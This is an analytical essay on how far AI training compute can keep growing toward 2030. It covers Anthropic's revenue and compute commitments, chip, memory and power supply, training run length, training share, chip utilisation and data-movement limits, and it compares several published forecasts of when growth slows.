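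Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published its accounts in autumn 2026 because it was preparing to go public. Its revenue was $4.73 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026). Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) gives a nine-month total of $33.2 billion, which leaves about $16.9 billion for the third quarter. That is a rate of $68 billion a year, two thirds of the $100 billion at which Nesov thought a winning company might settle if AI didn't improve much. That estimate now looks too low, although Anthropic still had an operating loss of 3% of revenue in that quarter.

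Anthropic's contracts are even larger, with $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases as of November, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, Observer reports. About $70.7 billion of that is due in the year to September 2027, roughly what the company would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate. The share sale and a private placement alongside it would bring in about $84.6 billion after fees, enough to cover a little more than that first year's payments.

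Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that about half of the total is due through 2030. That leaves about $380 billion for the period from October 2027 to the end of 2030, or almost $120 billion a year. The payments Anthropic has promised therefore grow only about 1.3 times a year, far less than 2.35 times. It can sign more contracts, though, and has another $150–175 billion of agreements without fixed dollar amounts.

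These contracts count against one part of Edelman and Ho's argument. Anthropic and its suppliers have made commitments many years ahead without waiting to see what each expansion earns. Google reported $924 billion of future purchase commitments of its own. But the risk Edelman and Ho had in mind remains. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic must pay for its computing whatever happens, while its customers can leave at any time. If demand fell short, payments on the old commitments would use up money that could have paid for the next system.

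### Chips and memory

The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year, according to Epoch AI, down from roughly 6 in 2023. Part of this growth comes from better chips. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, estimates that chips improve by a factor of 1.35 a year per unit of area. If chips stopped improving, only the growth in the total chip area produced would remain, which is a factor of about 1.9 a year (2.5 divided by 1.35).

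Dean expected output to grow by a factor of 1.65 a year until 2027, with advanced packaging and the manufacture of high-bandwidth memory limiting growth. Capacity for both rose about 2.5-fold in 2024. He assumed it would then double each year, but that harder manufacturing would cancel part of the gain.

Wafers were plentiful by comparison. In 2023, AI chips used at most 3% of the output of the two most advanced processes at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most AI chips. Dean expects wafers to become the limit after 2027 and output growth to slow to about 1.25x a year, because new factories take years to build.

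More investment would speed this up only partly. Epoch AI's study of what could limit training runs by 2030 found that TSMC raised its investment 15% a year from 2014 to 2023, while its wafer capacity grew 8% a year. If investment rose 50% a year instead, capacity would grow 27% a year under the same relationship.

Dean's figures can be used to check whether the world could supply the systems in Nesov's projection. The table measures computing power in H100-equivalents, each equal to one H100. The stock includes every AI chip made so far. Both cases assume that output grows 1.25 times a year from 2028. In one, chips keep improving 1.35 times a year, and in the other they stay as they are in 2026.

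| End of year | Leading system on trend | World stock, chips improving | World stock, chips stalled | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 15 million | 200 million | 130 million | 7% or 11% |
| 2030 | 190 million | 660 million | 280 million | 29% or 69% |

Epoch AI thinks that one developer may hold 10–40% of the world's AI chips and use up to 80% of its own for a training run, so a single run could use at most 32% of the world's chips. Within that limit, training compute could just barely stay on trend to 2030, and only if chips keep improving. Developers would probably run out of money first in either case, but if chips stopped improving, even a developer with an unlimited budget couldn't sustain the trend.

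The forecast may be too optimistic about the case where chips keep improving. Dean expected Rubin to reach 6e15 FLOP/s at 16 bits, but Nvidia's figure is 4e15. But sales have grown a little faster than he projected, and a stall would probably free some of the engineers and factories now busy with new designs.

Memory is the most immediate problem. According to Key4biz, Moody's finds that buyers have already reserved almost all the AI memory that manufacturers will make in 2027 and 2028. A developer that decided in 2027 to make up for a stall in chip improvement by using twice as many chips would have trouble getting the memory for them. Epoch AI's study cites a forecast that the volume of high-bandwidth memory would grow 45% a year from 2023 to 2028, while SK Hynix, the largest maker, expected demand to grow 60%. If each chip keeps the same amount of memory, the number of chips can't grow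 faster than the supply of memory for long.

A stall might ease the memory shortage slightly, because new chips often carry more memory. Nesov gives 14 terabytes for a GB200 rack and 20 for a GB300 rack with the same number of chip packages. If manufacturers stayed with the GB200, they could build more racks from the same supply of memory.

### What is feasible by 2030

Epoch AI's study uses 2024 data to estimate how large a training run each physical limit would allow by 2030. It assumes that money is available and hardware keeps improving.

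| Limit | Supply by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 gigawatts | 1e28 to 3e29 |
| Power across several US sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2e28 to 2e30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 1e29 to 5e30 |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6e28 to 2e32 |
| Delays within the cluster | – | 3e30 to 1e32 |

The table includes the last row because each training step takes a minimum time and has to wait for the one before it, however many chips the developer has. Overall, Epoch AI judged that a run of 2e29 FLOP, about 10,000 times GPT-4's, would probably be possible. It expected power to run short first, then chips.

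By late 2026 it is less clear which shortage is the most severe, and nobody has published a measurement that ranks them. Key4biz reports that memory for the next two years is nearly sold out, and that a connection to the electricity grid can take years in northern Virginia and up to ten years in parts of Europe. Several American projects are therefore building their own power supply. According to Fitzgerald, Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 from $175 billion to $170 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity. Microsoft's finance chief said that demand still exceeded supply. Memory seems the tightest until 2028, because a developer can put gas generators next to a data centre but can't make its own memory.

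### Why a stall makes power scarcer

The power a cluster needs is its speed divided by its energy efficiency, so if efficiency stops improving, power has to grow as fast as speed. Efficiency has recently improved by a factor of 1.3 a year. After four years without that progress, a developer would need nearly three times as much power to reach the same speed.

Epoch AI estimated the power needed for a 2e29 FLOP training run in 2030 by scaling up from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s. Including cooling and other equipment, each chip needed up to 1,700 watts, for a total of up to 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI expected hardware to be four times as efficient by then, 8-bit numbers to halve the power again, and training to last three times as long. Together these reduce the power by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times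 as much as Llama's, or 6 gigawatts.

Without any improvement in efficiency since the H100, the same run would need about 23 gigawatts. Blackwell already does about 1.5 times as much computation per watt as the H100 at 16 bits, and if efficiency stayed there, the run would need about 15 gigawatts. That is almost twice the 8 gigawatts that Epoch AI thought the best-supplied American company could combine from several sites by 2030. With 8 gigawatts and chips no more efficient than Blackwell, the largest run would be about 1e29 FLOP, half of what Epoch AI expected to be possible.

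A developer that tried to stay on Nesov's trend would face the problem earlier. His 2028 system has ten times the computing power of Colossus 2, and today's largest data centres use nearly a gigawatt, so with today's chips the system would need close to 10 gigawatts. He estimates that the buildings and power for a 5-gigawatt project cost $60 billion. At that rate, they would add about $120 billion to the $330 billion for hardware.

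Electricity would still be cheap compared with the chips. Epoch AI calculated that even if developers paid for new gas power plants with carbon capture, power would add only about 20% to the cost of an H100. It expected this to rise to 40% by 2030, because chips' cost per operation improves faster than their energy efficiency. If neither improved, the figure would stay at about 20%. If only efficiency stalled and the cost per operation fell to an eighth, as Epoch AI assumed it would by 2030, power would cost more than the chips.

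Getting the power in time is the harder part. According to the same study, companies can build gas plants in under two years, but new transformers can take up to two years to arrive. A grid connection in the United States takes about five years on average, and new transmission lines take about ten. If chips stopped improving in 2027, a developer could add gas generators by 2029, but most new grid connections would not be ready before 2030.

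In 2026, Nesov gave a slower forecast than the year before. He estimates that the largest models of 2026 took about 1e27 FLOP and 300 megawatts to train, and expects 2e29 FLOP and 10 gigawatts in 2031. In this forecast, training compute grows by a factor of 2.9 a year while power doubles each year. The remaining factor of about 1.4 a year has to come from more efficient chips, smaller number formats or longer runs. Without any of these gains, 10 gigawatts would support a run of only about 3e28 FLOP in 2031, a sixth of his forecast.

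## Adding longer runs, a larger training share and fuller use of each chip

A developer that can't get better chips, or more of them, can still increase training compute by running its cluster for longer, moving chips from other work to training, or using each chip more fully. Each of these options has a limit, and some of the gains overlap.

### Why developers don't train for years

A very long run loses to one that starts later. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, imagine a developer who has a fixed budget and wants the most training compute by a certain date. If it buys its chips early, they run for longer, but they are worse than the chips it could have bought by waiting. Suppose price-performance grows at a steady rate g, the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. Chips bought L years before the deadline then do an amount of work proportional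 to

L × e^(−gL)

This is largest when L = 1/g. Sevilla and colleagues put g at 0.281, or growth by a factor of 1.32 a year, so the best run would last about 3.6 years.

Training methods improve faster than chips, and a developer largely has to settle on a method when the run begins. If methods improve at a rate s, the best run length falls to 1/(g + s). The 2022 estimate of s came from image-recognition models and gave a best length of 1.2 years. Epoch AI later repeated the calculation using a threefold yearly reduction in the compute needed for a given result, due to better methods, and price-performance growth of 1.35 times a year. The natural logarithms of these factors give s = 1.10 and g = 0.30, so the best length is 8.6 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

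Epoch AI compared this limit with the length of actual runs, which it estimated from 38 large language models. If that trend continues, runs will reach the 8.6-month limit in May 2027. The 90% interval is August 2025 to September 2029, so some developers may already have reached it.

If chips stop improving, a developer gains less by waiting, so the best length for a training run increases. With g at zero and methods still improving threefold a year, it is 10.9 months instead of 8.6. The table repeats the calculation for the low and high ends of Epoch AI's range for how fast methods improve.

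| Yearly improvement in methods | Best length, chips improving 1.35 times a year | Best length, chips stalled |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 12.1 months | 17.3 months |
| 3 times | 8.6 months | 10.9 months |
| 6 times | 5.7 months | 6.7 months |

In the middle row, a stall in chip improvement raises the training compute of the longest sensible run by only about a quarter. Runs growing 1.4 times a year would reach the new limit in early 2028, about eight months after they would have reached the old one.

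Developers have little reason to extend runs to the limit, because the formula is quite flat near its peak. With chips improving, a six-month run gets 94% of the benefit of an 8.6-month run, counting the better methods available to a run that starts later. A three-month run gets about two thirds. With stalled chips the figures are 86% and 57%, so the case for longer runs is stronger but not overwhelming.

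A developer whose budget is growing fast does better to start later with more chips, which shortens its best run length. In May 2026 Sevilla and colleagues added a case in which a developer keeps buying chips during the run but can't change its training method. With Epoch AI's newer growth rates and spending that grows 2.4-fold a year, their equation gives a best length of 6.9 months if chips keep improving and 8.0 months if they stop. The 10.9 months therefore apply best to a developer whose chips have stopped improving and whose budget is flat.

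Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* takes a simpler approach and assumes that no run will last more than a year. Training compute has grown by a factor of 4.8 a year since 2020, while the compute that the same hardware could deliver in a full year has grown by a factor of 3.2. The two trends would meet in March 2029 (90% interval February 2028 to November 2030), and growth would then fall to the slower rate. That rate could be anywhere from 2.3 to 4.3 times a year, because only 19 of the 42 models had enough data to estimate it. If developers accepted three-year runs, the date would move to 2031.

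The two estimates disagree mainly because they use different caps on run length. If runs reach 8.6 months in May 2027 and keep growing at the same rate, they will reach a year in May 2028, ten months before the second estimate's date. The rest of the gap comes from the data and from comparing trends in compute rather than in time.

#### Signs that runs are getting shorter

Glenn Lockwood, who worked on Microsoft's largest training clusters and is now at the data company VAST, thinks developers are moving toward shorter training runs. In *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* (2026), he describes data from a couple of dozen production training runs that lasted hours or days rather than weeks or months. One reason is that new hardware fails in ways nobody has seen before, so a long run needs specialists on duty day and night, and few people want to do that work a second time. Another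 is that a run can go irrecoverably wrong, and a developer would rather find that out after a few hours than after several weeks.

Lockwood prepared the talk in 90 minutes and calls it partly fact, partly extrapolation and partly opinion. His runs used moderately sized models, so they can't show how long the largest runs last. A shorter run also doesn't necessarily use less training compute, because ten times as many chips can do a month's work in three days. But a developer that can't get the extra chips would have to train for longer and put up with the staffing and the failures.

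The compute that longer runs could add depends on how long runs are now. Epoch AI's trend implies about 7.3 months in late 2026, and extending runs from there to the 10.9-month limit would multiply compute by 1.5. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, took between 90 and 165 days to train. If runs are still about that long, extending them to the same limit would multiply compute by roughly 2.6.

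### Moving chips to the training run

Final training runs take up a small share of a developer's spending on computing. Using figures that OpenAI had shown to investors, Epoch AI estimated that the company spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, including $1.8 billion to serve users and $5 billion for research and development. The research and development figure is partly a guess, because OpenAI spreads some of the cost over several years and Epoch AI had to assume it was two years. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final runs for all the models released from this work cost about $500 million, or roughly 10% of research and development spending and 7% of all computing spending.

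Two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, look similar. Denain and Wu found from documents the companies published before going public that final runs took 22.6% and 12.3% of the companies' research and development computing, respectively. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data (text generated by models to train other models) and models that were never released.

Edelman and Ho base their one to two extra years of fast growth on this slack. If a developer raises the share of its chips used for its main run from 10% to 40%, training compute rises fourfold with no new chips. For training compute to grow 5 times a year while the stock of computing grows 2.2 times, the share has to grow 2.27 times a year (5 divided by 2.2). It would reach 23% after one year and 40% after about 1.7 years, in line with their estimate. Another year at that rate would require 91% of the developer's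 chips, leaving almost nothing for its users.

A stall in chip improvement shortens this period. Edelman and Ho's figure of 2.2 is the yearly growth in OpenAI's spending on computing, which rose from about $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion in mid-2025. If each dollar also bought 1.3 times as much computing every year, the stock of computing would grow 2.9-fold a year, and the same fourfold rise in the training share would last 2.5 years. If chips stall, the stock grows only as fast as spending, and the rise in the share lasts 1.7 years.

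Spending has grown faster since then. Epoch AI's overview page, *AI scaling*, puts the growth in computing spending at 3 times a year for OpenAI and 4 times for Anthropic. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. If the stock of chips grows 3 times a year, a fourfold rise in the share used for training would let training compute grow 5 times a year for 2.7 years, even if chips stopped improving. This is still a one-off gain, and it would last that long only if spending continued at this pace.

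#### Counting the same chips twice

If the training share is measured over a whole year, it already depends on the length of the run, so multiplying the two gains counts a longer run twice. A developer that trains on a quarter of its chips for four months uses a twelfth of its computing for the year. If it trains on the same chips for eight months, the yearly share and the run length both double, but training compute also doubles rather than quadruples. Measuring the share of chips used for training during the run avoids this double counting.

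For GPT-4.5 that share was higher than 7%. At $2 an hour, $7 billion would rent about 400,000 H100s for a year. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s, or 10% to 25% of that number. The example above starts from the bottom of this range, but starting from 25%, a rise to 40% would multiply training compute by only 1.6.

#### What the other chips were doing

Moving chips to the main run leaves fewer for experiments. If OpenAI had used 40% of its 2024 computing for final training runs instead of 7%, and still served its users, it would have had about $2.3 billion of computing left for other research and development instead of $4.5 billion. Developers use experiments to find better training methods and to check whether a new design is worth a large run. A developer might halve its experiments for one important model, but it would be hard to do so for years.

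Dean's 2025 forecast doesn't show this happening either. In it, the leading company in 2027 uses about 20% of its computing for training runs, 35% for experiments and 20% for synthetic data.

The training share can also fall. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, even though OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development was on course to rise from about $5 billion to $9 billion. A bigger final run would have taken more time, and OpenAI was under strong pressure to release something. Epoch AI expected the next flagship model to return to larger runs. The reserve had grown by then, but the episode suggests that a developer may leave it unused for years if smaller runs produce a good enough model.

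A developer could also rent chips from other companies, as Anthropic already does from SpaceX. According to Epoch AI, the five developers with the most computing power probably had less than half of the world's AI computing power between them at the end of 2025. Google and Meta together own about a third, but need much of it for cloud customers and for recommending posts and videos. The developer would have to outbid the current users, so renting would help only if it was short of chips rather than money.

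### Getting more out of each chip

*Yes, AGI Can Happen*, Dan Fu's reply to Dettmers on Fu's own website, relies largely on chip utilisation. According to Together AI's summary, the examples behind his figure of about 20% are two large models, DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 4. Utilisation is often below 10% when models are serving users.

Raising utilisation from 20% to 40% doubles training compute, which equals about six months of growth at 4.2 times a year or two years at 1.4 times a year.

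That doubling is probably most of the gain available. Nesov's 40% is already optimistic by some standards. Denain and Wu use 15% to 35% for the main stage of training, although their range is for the H800, which has the same peak speed as the H100 but slower memory and links.

The number format can make a chip's unused capacity look larger than it is. An H100 that achieves 400 trillion FLOP/s is at 40% of its 16-bit peak but only 20% of its 8-bit peak, for the same work. The summary gives Fu's 20% figure without a number format. If the figure refers to 8-bit training, some of the apparent waste comes from measuring against the higher peak. A developer that has already counted a doubling from the switch to 8 bits can't also assume its old utilisation, unless its software and memory have kept pace with the higher peak.

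Reinforcement learning lowers average utilisation because the model has to generate a lot of text. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning in the main part of their article and 1% to 10% in the appendix. If a developer reaches 40% in the main stage but then spends half of its chip time on reinforcement learning at 10%, its average is 25%, and most of the improvement is lost.

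Bigger clusters are also harder to keep busy. Machine Heart's *Musk’s 550K Nvidia GPUs Achieve Only 11% Utilization* relays a report by the news site The Information that xAI got about 11% utilisation from some 550,000 GPUs. The article compares this to running 60,000 GPUs, but they would have to run at full speed, which nobody achieves. At 40% utilisation, xAI would have needed about 150,000 GPUs to do the same work. The 11% figure is second-hand and seems to describe a whole fleet rather than one training run, so it is weak evidence about the best runs.

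#### Models from older chips

Fu also argues that clusters of 100,000 or more of the newest chips had hardly contributed to the models people were judging in late 2025.

Judging a hardware slowdown by the models of the day can be misleading, because their developers may still be able to upgrade to faster existing chips. A developer that replaces H100s with Blackwell packages gets 2.5 times the 16-bit speed from the same number of chips, even if Nvidia never designs a better one. That is equivalent to more than two and a half years of growth in chip speed at the past rate of 1.41 times a year. But once the replacement is complete, it provides no further growth. The leading systems of 2026 already use Blackwell, and their next upgrade is Rubin, which is 1.6 times as fast at 16 bits.

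### Why very large clusters waste more

Utilisation can also fall as runs get larger. A cluster divides each matrix multiplication among its chips. If the work is represented as a cube, its volume is the arithmetic and its surface area is the data that has to move. When eight times as many chips share the cube, each gets a piece with sides half as long. Each chip then does an eighth of the arithmetic but moves a quarter of the data, which is twice as much data per operation. At some point, the chips spend more time waiting for data than calculating.

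*Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) models this mathematically. An H100 working in 8 bits needs pieces about 900 numbers wide for its memory to keep up. The links between servers are slower, so an eight-chip server working in 16 bits needs to handle a piece of a layer about 26,000 numbers wide.

Developers can keep the pieces large by making the whole cube larger, but only within limits. They can process more text in each training step, which adjusts the model according to its average error over a batch of text. Beyond a certain batch size, however, more text hardly improves the adjustment. Developers can also make the model's layers wider, but they usually add layers too as models grow, and the layers have to run one after another.

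Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated three-month runs and looked for the size at which utilisation falls below 80% of what a single chip can sustain. With H100s in eight-chip servers, this happens at 2e28 FLOP for ordinary models. It happens at 7e28 for sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each piece of text. They also give a rounder figure of about 1e28. A three-month run of that size, at 40% utilisation, would need

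1e28 ÷ (1e15 × 0.4 × 7.9 million seconds) ≈ 3.2 million H100s

With Rubin packages, which are four times as fast at 16 bits, the same run would need about 800,000.

#### How a stall affects the limit

If chips stop improving, this limit stays the same, and a developer gets closer to it with every cluster it adds. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula, doubling a chip's arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth and link speed quadruples the limit.

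Increasing arithmetic speed alone lowers the limit on the size of a training run, because a faster chip spends more of its time waiting for data. This is why the simulated limit is 2e28 FLOP for the H100 but 3e28 for the older A100. If arithmetic speed stalled while memory and links kept improving, that would therefore help very large runs. If every H100 could exchange data with every other at the speed now possible inside a server, the limit for ordinary models would rise from 2e28 to 4e29 FLOP. Racks that link 72 Blackwell or Rubin packages provide part of that improvement.

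The limit on training compute grows with the square of the run length. If a run lasts twice as long, the developer can train a model with twice as many parameters. The larger model has bigger matrices to divide, so twice as many chips can work on it efficiently. Twice as many chips running for twice as long provide four times the compute. The table applies this relationship to the simulated limit for ordinary models on H100s.

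| Run length | Largest efficient run (FLOP) | H100s needed at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2e28 | 6 million |
| 6 months | 8e28 | 13 million |
| 8.6 months | 1.6e29 | 18 million |
| 10.9 months | 2.6e29 | 23 million |

Epoch AI thought a training run of 2e29 FLOP would be possible by 2030. On H100s, that run would be efficient only if it lasted at least nine and a half months. A developer that had planned to use extra months for a bigger run might need them just to use its chips efficiently.

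Growth can continue for a while past the limit. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect utilisation to fall roughly with the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips, so ten times as many chips would still give about five times the speed. A developer with plenty of power and cheap chips that are no longer improving might accept the lower utilisation.

Delays within the cluster set a harder limit at around 1e31 FLOP. Under Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's assumptions, one training step of a 100-layer model takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, so at most about 2.2 billion steps fit into three months. At 4 million tokens a step, the model could train on at most 9 quadrillion tokens. Training a model of matching size on that many tokens would take about 2e31 FLOP, tens of thousands of times the compute of the runs of early 2025.

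Reinforcement learning may run short of steps earlier. Nesov points out that older chips generate text slowly, so developers use larger batches and have time for fewer steps in a run of a few months. If so, a stall in memory speed would hurt this stage more than the simulations of ordinary training suggest.

All these limits depend heavily on how fast the useful batch size grows with training compute. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume it rises with the sixth root. DeepSeek's researchers found growth closer to the cube root, which would raise the limit on H100s from 2e28 to 3e33 FLOP, far more than any developer could afford. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think this is too optimistic, partly because many of DeepSeek's models were small for the amount of text they were trained on. However, their own simulation leaves out chip failures, so its limits are too high. The 1e28 figure is best read as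 the size of training run at which developers can no longer count on good utilisation.

### Training at several sites at once

Spreading a run over several data centres gives a developer more chips and power than any one site can supply. Epoch AI says that GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were both trained on several clusters. Microsoft is building several Fairwater systems with the stated aim of training across distant regions. Lockwood describes the design as a 450-megawatt system that links hundreds of thousands of GPUs. He doubts that developers need such systems, and attributes their construction mostly to decisions made when GPT-4 was new.

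The easiest way to split a run between sites is to give each a full copy of the model and its own part of the batch. The sites then only have to exchange their adjustments to the parameters at every step. With two sites, each receives about one number per parameter, which is 2 terabytes for a model with a trillion parameters at 16 bits. If a step takes ten seconds, the connection has to carry 200 gigabytes a second, about half the network speed that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume for a single server with eight H100s. Long-distance delay also matters little, because the sites wait for each other only about twice per step rather than at every layer.

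With this method, however, each site needs its own part of the batch, so once the batch has reached its largest useful size, adding a site makes each part smaller. Training at several sites therefore gets around a shortage of power at one location but does not raise the data-movement limit.

So far, single sites have grown fast enough that developers don't have to rely on splitting runs across sites. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity in one data centre has grown about 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, doubling every seven months, while the computing power of all AI chips sold has grown about 2.5-fold a year. The largest sites can't outgrow chip sales indefinitely. If chips stopped improving, each site would also need more electricity for the same computing than with better chips, so developers would have to split their runs sooner.

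## Turning the assumptions into a date

A developer that wants its training systems to keep growing at the same pace has to pay for whatever growth better hardware doesn't supply. If computing power has to grow by a factor of g a year and a dollar buys h times as much computing each year, the cost of the largest system grows by a factor of g/h a year. It reaches the most that a developer can pay after

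T = ln(ceiling / present cost) / ln(g / h)

- T is the time until the ceiling binds, in years.
- The ceiling is the most that a developer can or will spend on one training system.
- The present cost is the cost of the largest system at the start.
- g is the yearly growth factor of computing power that the developer wants to keep up.
- h is the yearly growth factor of price-performance. A complete stall in chips, prices included, is h = 1.0.
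- ln is the natural logarithm.

### A worked example

The present cost is roughly $25 billion, based on OpenAI's system in Abilene. That system has about 11 times the computing power of the 100,000-H100 systems of 2024, so computing power has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year, the same rate as the record for computing capacity at one site. Epoch AI's list of sites has Abilene reaching the equivalent of a million H100s at the start of November 2026, so the projection starts then.

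The example uses Nesov's cost figures for 2028 and 2030, $140 billion and $770 billion, as ceilings. With the $140 billion ceiling and h = 1.4, the cost can rise 5.6-fold before reaching it. The cost rises 2.36-fold a year, so T = 1.72 / 0.86 = 2.0 years.

| Ceiling | h | Growth lasts | Until | Growth afterwards | System in late 2030, relative to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $140 billion | 1.4 | 2.0 years | late 2028 | 1.4 times a year | 22 times |
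| $140 billion | 1.0 | 1.4 years | spring 2028 | none | 5.6 times |
| $770 billion | 1.4 | 4.0 years | late 2030 | 1.4 times a year | 118 times |
| $770 billion | 1.0 | 2.9 years | autumn 2029 | none | 31 times |

If chips stop improving, the period of fast growth is 28% shorter whatever the spending ceiling, because h appears only in the denominator. The ceiling matters more than the stall, since a developer with stalled chips and $770 billion would have a bigger system in 2030 than one with improving chips and $140 billion.

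Growth after the ceiling equals h if each system replaces the last and costs the same. Growth slows more gradually if a developer keeps its old chips and buys the same amount of new ones every year. If its stock has been growing 3.3-fold a year, 70% of its chips are less than a year old. If it then buys that amount again each year and chips don't improve, its stock grows 1.7-fold in the first year, 1.4-fold in the second and 1.3-fold in the third. Epoch AI makes the same point about flat spending in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) and sees no reason to expect a "wall" in 2029.

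The formula also assumes that developers hold g steady until their spending reaches the ceiling. If their spending instead grew by a factor of only 1.7 a year, as it has recently at the four biggest technology companies, it would take 3.2 years rather than 2.0 to reach the $140 billion ceiling. But with h = 1.4, the annual growth factor of computing power would drop immediately from 3.3 to 2.4, so the slowdown would start earlier even though spending reached the ceiling later.

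### Whether this gives Dettmers's one to two years

This calculation is a reconstruction, not Dettmers's own. It gives one to two years only with the lower ceiling, and with that ceiling the result is the same whether or not chips stall.

The calendar dates fit less well because the example starts eleven months after he wrote. Even if chips stopped improving, money would run out within his window, which ends in December 2027, only if the spending ceiling were between about $28 billion and $94 billion.

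That looks too low. Investors have lent nearly $50 billion for Anthropic's computing alone, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). About $34.5 billion of it buys more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips, and $15.2 billion pays for five data centres. Anthropic had less than $9 billion of annualised revenue when it announced the plan in November 2025.

Lenders also relied on Anthropic's suppliers. Broadcom, which supplies the TPU systems, promised to cover much of the loss on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. The other $4.5 billion lacks that promise and is repaid last, so it pays 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the $30 billion. Google gave similar support for the data centres. The ceiling therefore depends on both what a developer earns and how much risk its suppliers will take on.

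Broadcom and the lenders describe the deal as the first on a platform meant to support more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. At the same price per gigawatt, the platform would need up to $690 billion of debt, spread over several developers and many sites. A single $770 billion system is much harder to imagine, since it would equal about half of the worldwide AI investment UBS forecasts for 2028.

A middle case might be $300 billion, a fifth of that investment. If h is 1.3, the earlier best guess for the years to 2030, fast growth would last 2.7 years, until the summer of 2029. If chips stopped improving, it would last 2.1 years, until the end of 2028. The $300 billion is a judgement about what investors will tolerate, which nobody has measured.

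### What the one-time reserves add

Longer runs and a larger training share multiply training compute without requiring more hardware, so they have the same effect in the formula as raising the ceiling. Multiplying compute by R this way adds ln(R) / ln(g/h) years. Doubling either compute or the ceiling adds about ten months if h = 1.4 and about seven months if chips have stalled.

The remaining reserve depends on how developers train now. In the small case below, runs already last 7.3 months and use a quarter of a developer's chips. In the large case, they last 4.2 months and use a tenth. In both cases, the developer raises the share to 40% and extends its runs to the longest useful length, which is 8.6 months if chips keep improving and 10.9 if they stall. With improving chips, the reserve is a factor of 1.9 in the small case and 8.2 in the large case. With stalled chips, it is 2.4 in the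 small case and 10.4 in the large case.

| Ceiling | h | No reserve | Small reserve | Large reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $140 billion | 1.4 | 2.0 years | 2.8 years | 4.5 years |
| $140 billion | 1.0 | 1.4 years | 2.2 years | 3.4 years |
| $770 billion | 1.4 | 4.0 years | 4.7 years | 6.5 years |
| $770 billion | 1.0 | 2.9 years | 3.6 years | 4.8 years |

The plausible range for h matters less than either the ceiling or the reserve. Between h = 1.1 and h = 1.5, the result without a reserve goes from 1.6 to 2.2 years for the lower ceiling and from 3.1 to 4.3 years for the higher one. The table leaves out utilisation, which could move either way.

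These extra months exist only if developers save the reserve until they reach the ceiling, and they seem to be using it already. Systems are growing 3.3 times a year and runs are lengthening 1.4 times a year, which together would multiply training compute by 4.6 a year. That is close to the recorded growth, which Epoch AI estimates at 5 times a year, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. If runs keep lengthening at this rate, they will reach their longest useful length in 2027 or early 2028, before developers reach the ceiling in any row of the table. The small reserve is therefore the safer assumption, and developers may have used part of even that by the time they reach the ceiling.

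Growth in training compute would probably slow twice, first from about 5 times a year to somewhere near 3.3 when runs stop getting longer, and then to h when the money runs out.

### The published dates side by side

Most of the published forecasts give a date between late 2026 and 2029, but they don't confirm one another because each describes a different limit.

| Forecast | Counted from | Date | Limit | What happens next |
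|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dettmers | December 2025 | December 2026 to December 2027 | Physical feasibility, with chips no longer improving | Further improvement becomes infeasible |
| Edelman and Ho | September 2025 | September 2026 to September 2027 | Developers can't keep raising the training share | Training compute slows towards the growth of the stock, which is itself slowing |
| Run length (Epoch AI) | Trend since 2020 | May 2027 (August 2025 to September 2029) | Runs beyond about nine months don't pay | Growth slows unless developers add chips faster |
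| Data movement (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph) | November 2024 | About late 2027 | 1e28 FLOP in a three-month run on the chips of 2024 | Utilisation falls, with an absolute limit near 1e31 FLOP |
| Nesov | The systems of 2022 to 2026 | 2027 to 2029 | Funding, if AI is not a transformative success | Growth of 1.4 times a year |
| Share of the world's computing (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | Late 2028 to 2031 | Leading developers run out of other users' chips to take over | Their growth slows to that of total production |

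The last row is based on Epoch AI's illustration, in which Anthropic and OpenAI together have 20% of the world's AI computing, and their computing grows fourfold a year while the world's grows threefold. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. After that, their computing can keep growing fourfold a year only if worldwide spending more than doubles every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

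Of the six forecasts, only Dettmers's rests on the claim that chips have stopped improving. Nesov, Edelman and Ho, and Epoch AI (in both its forecasts) would still expect a slowdown if chips kept improving at the usual rate. A slowdown in 2028 would therefore be weak evidence that Dettmers was right about chips.

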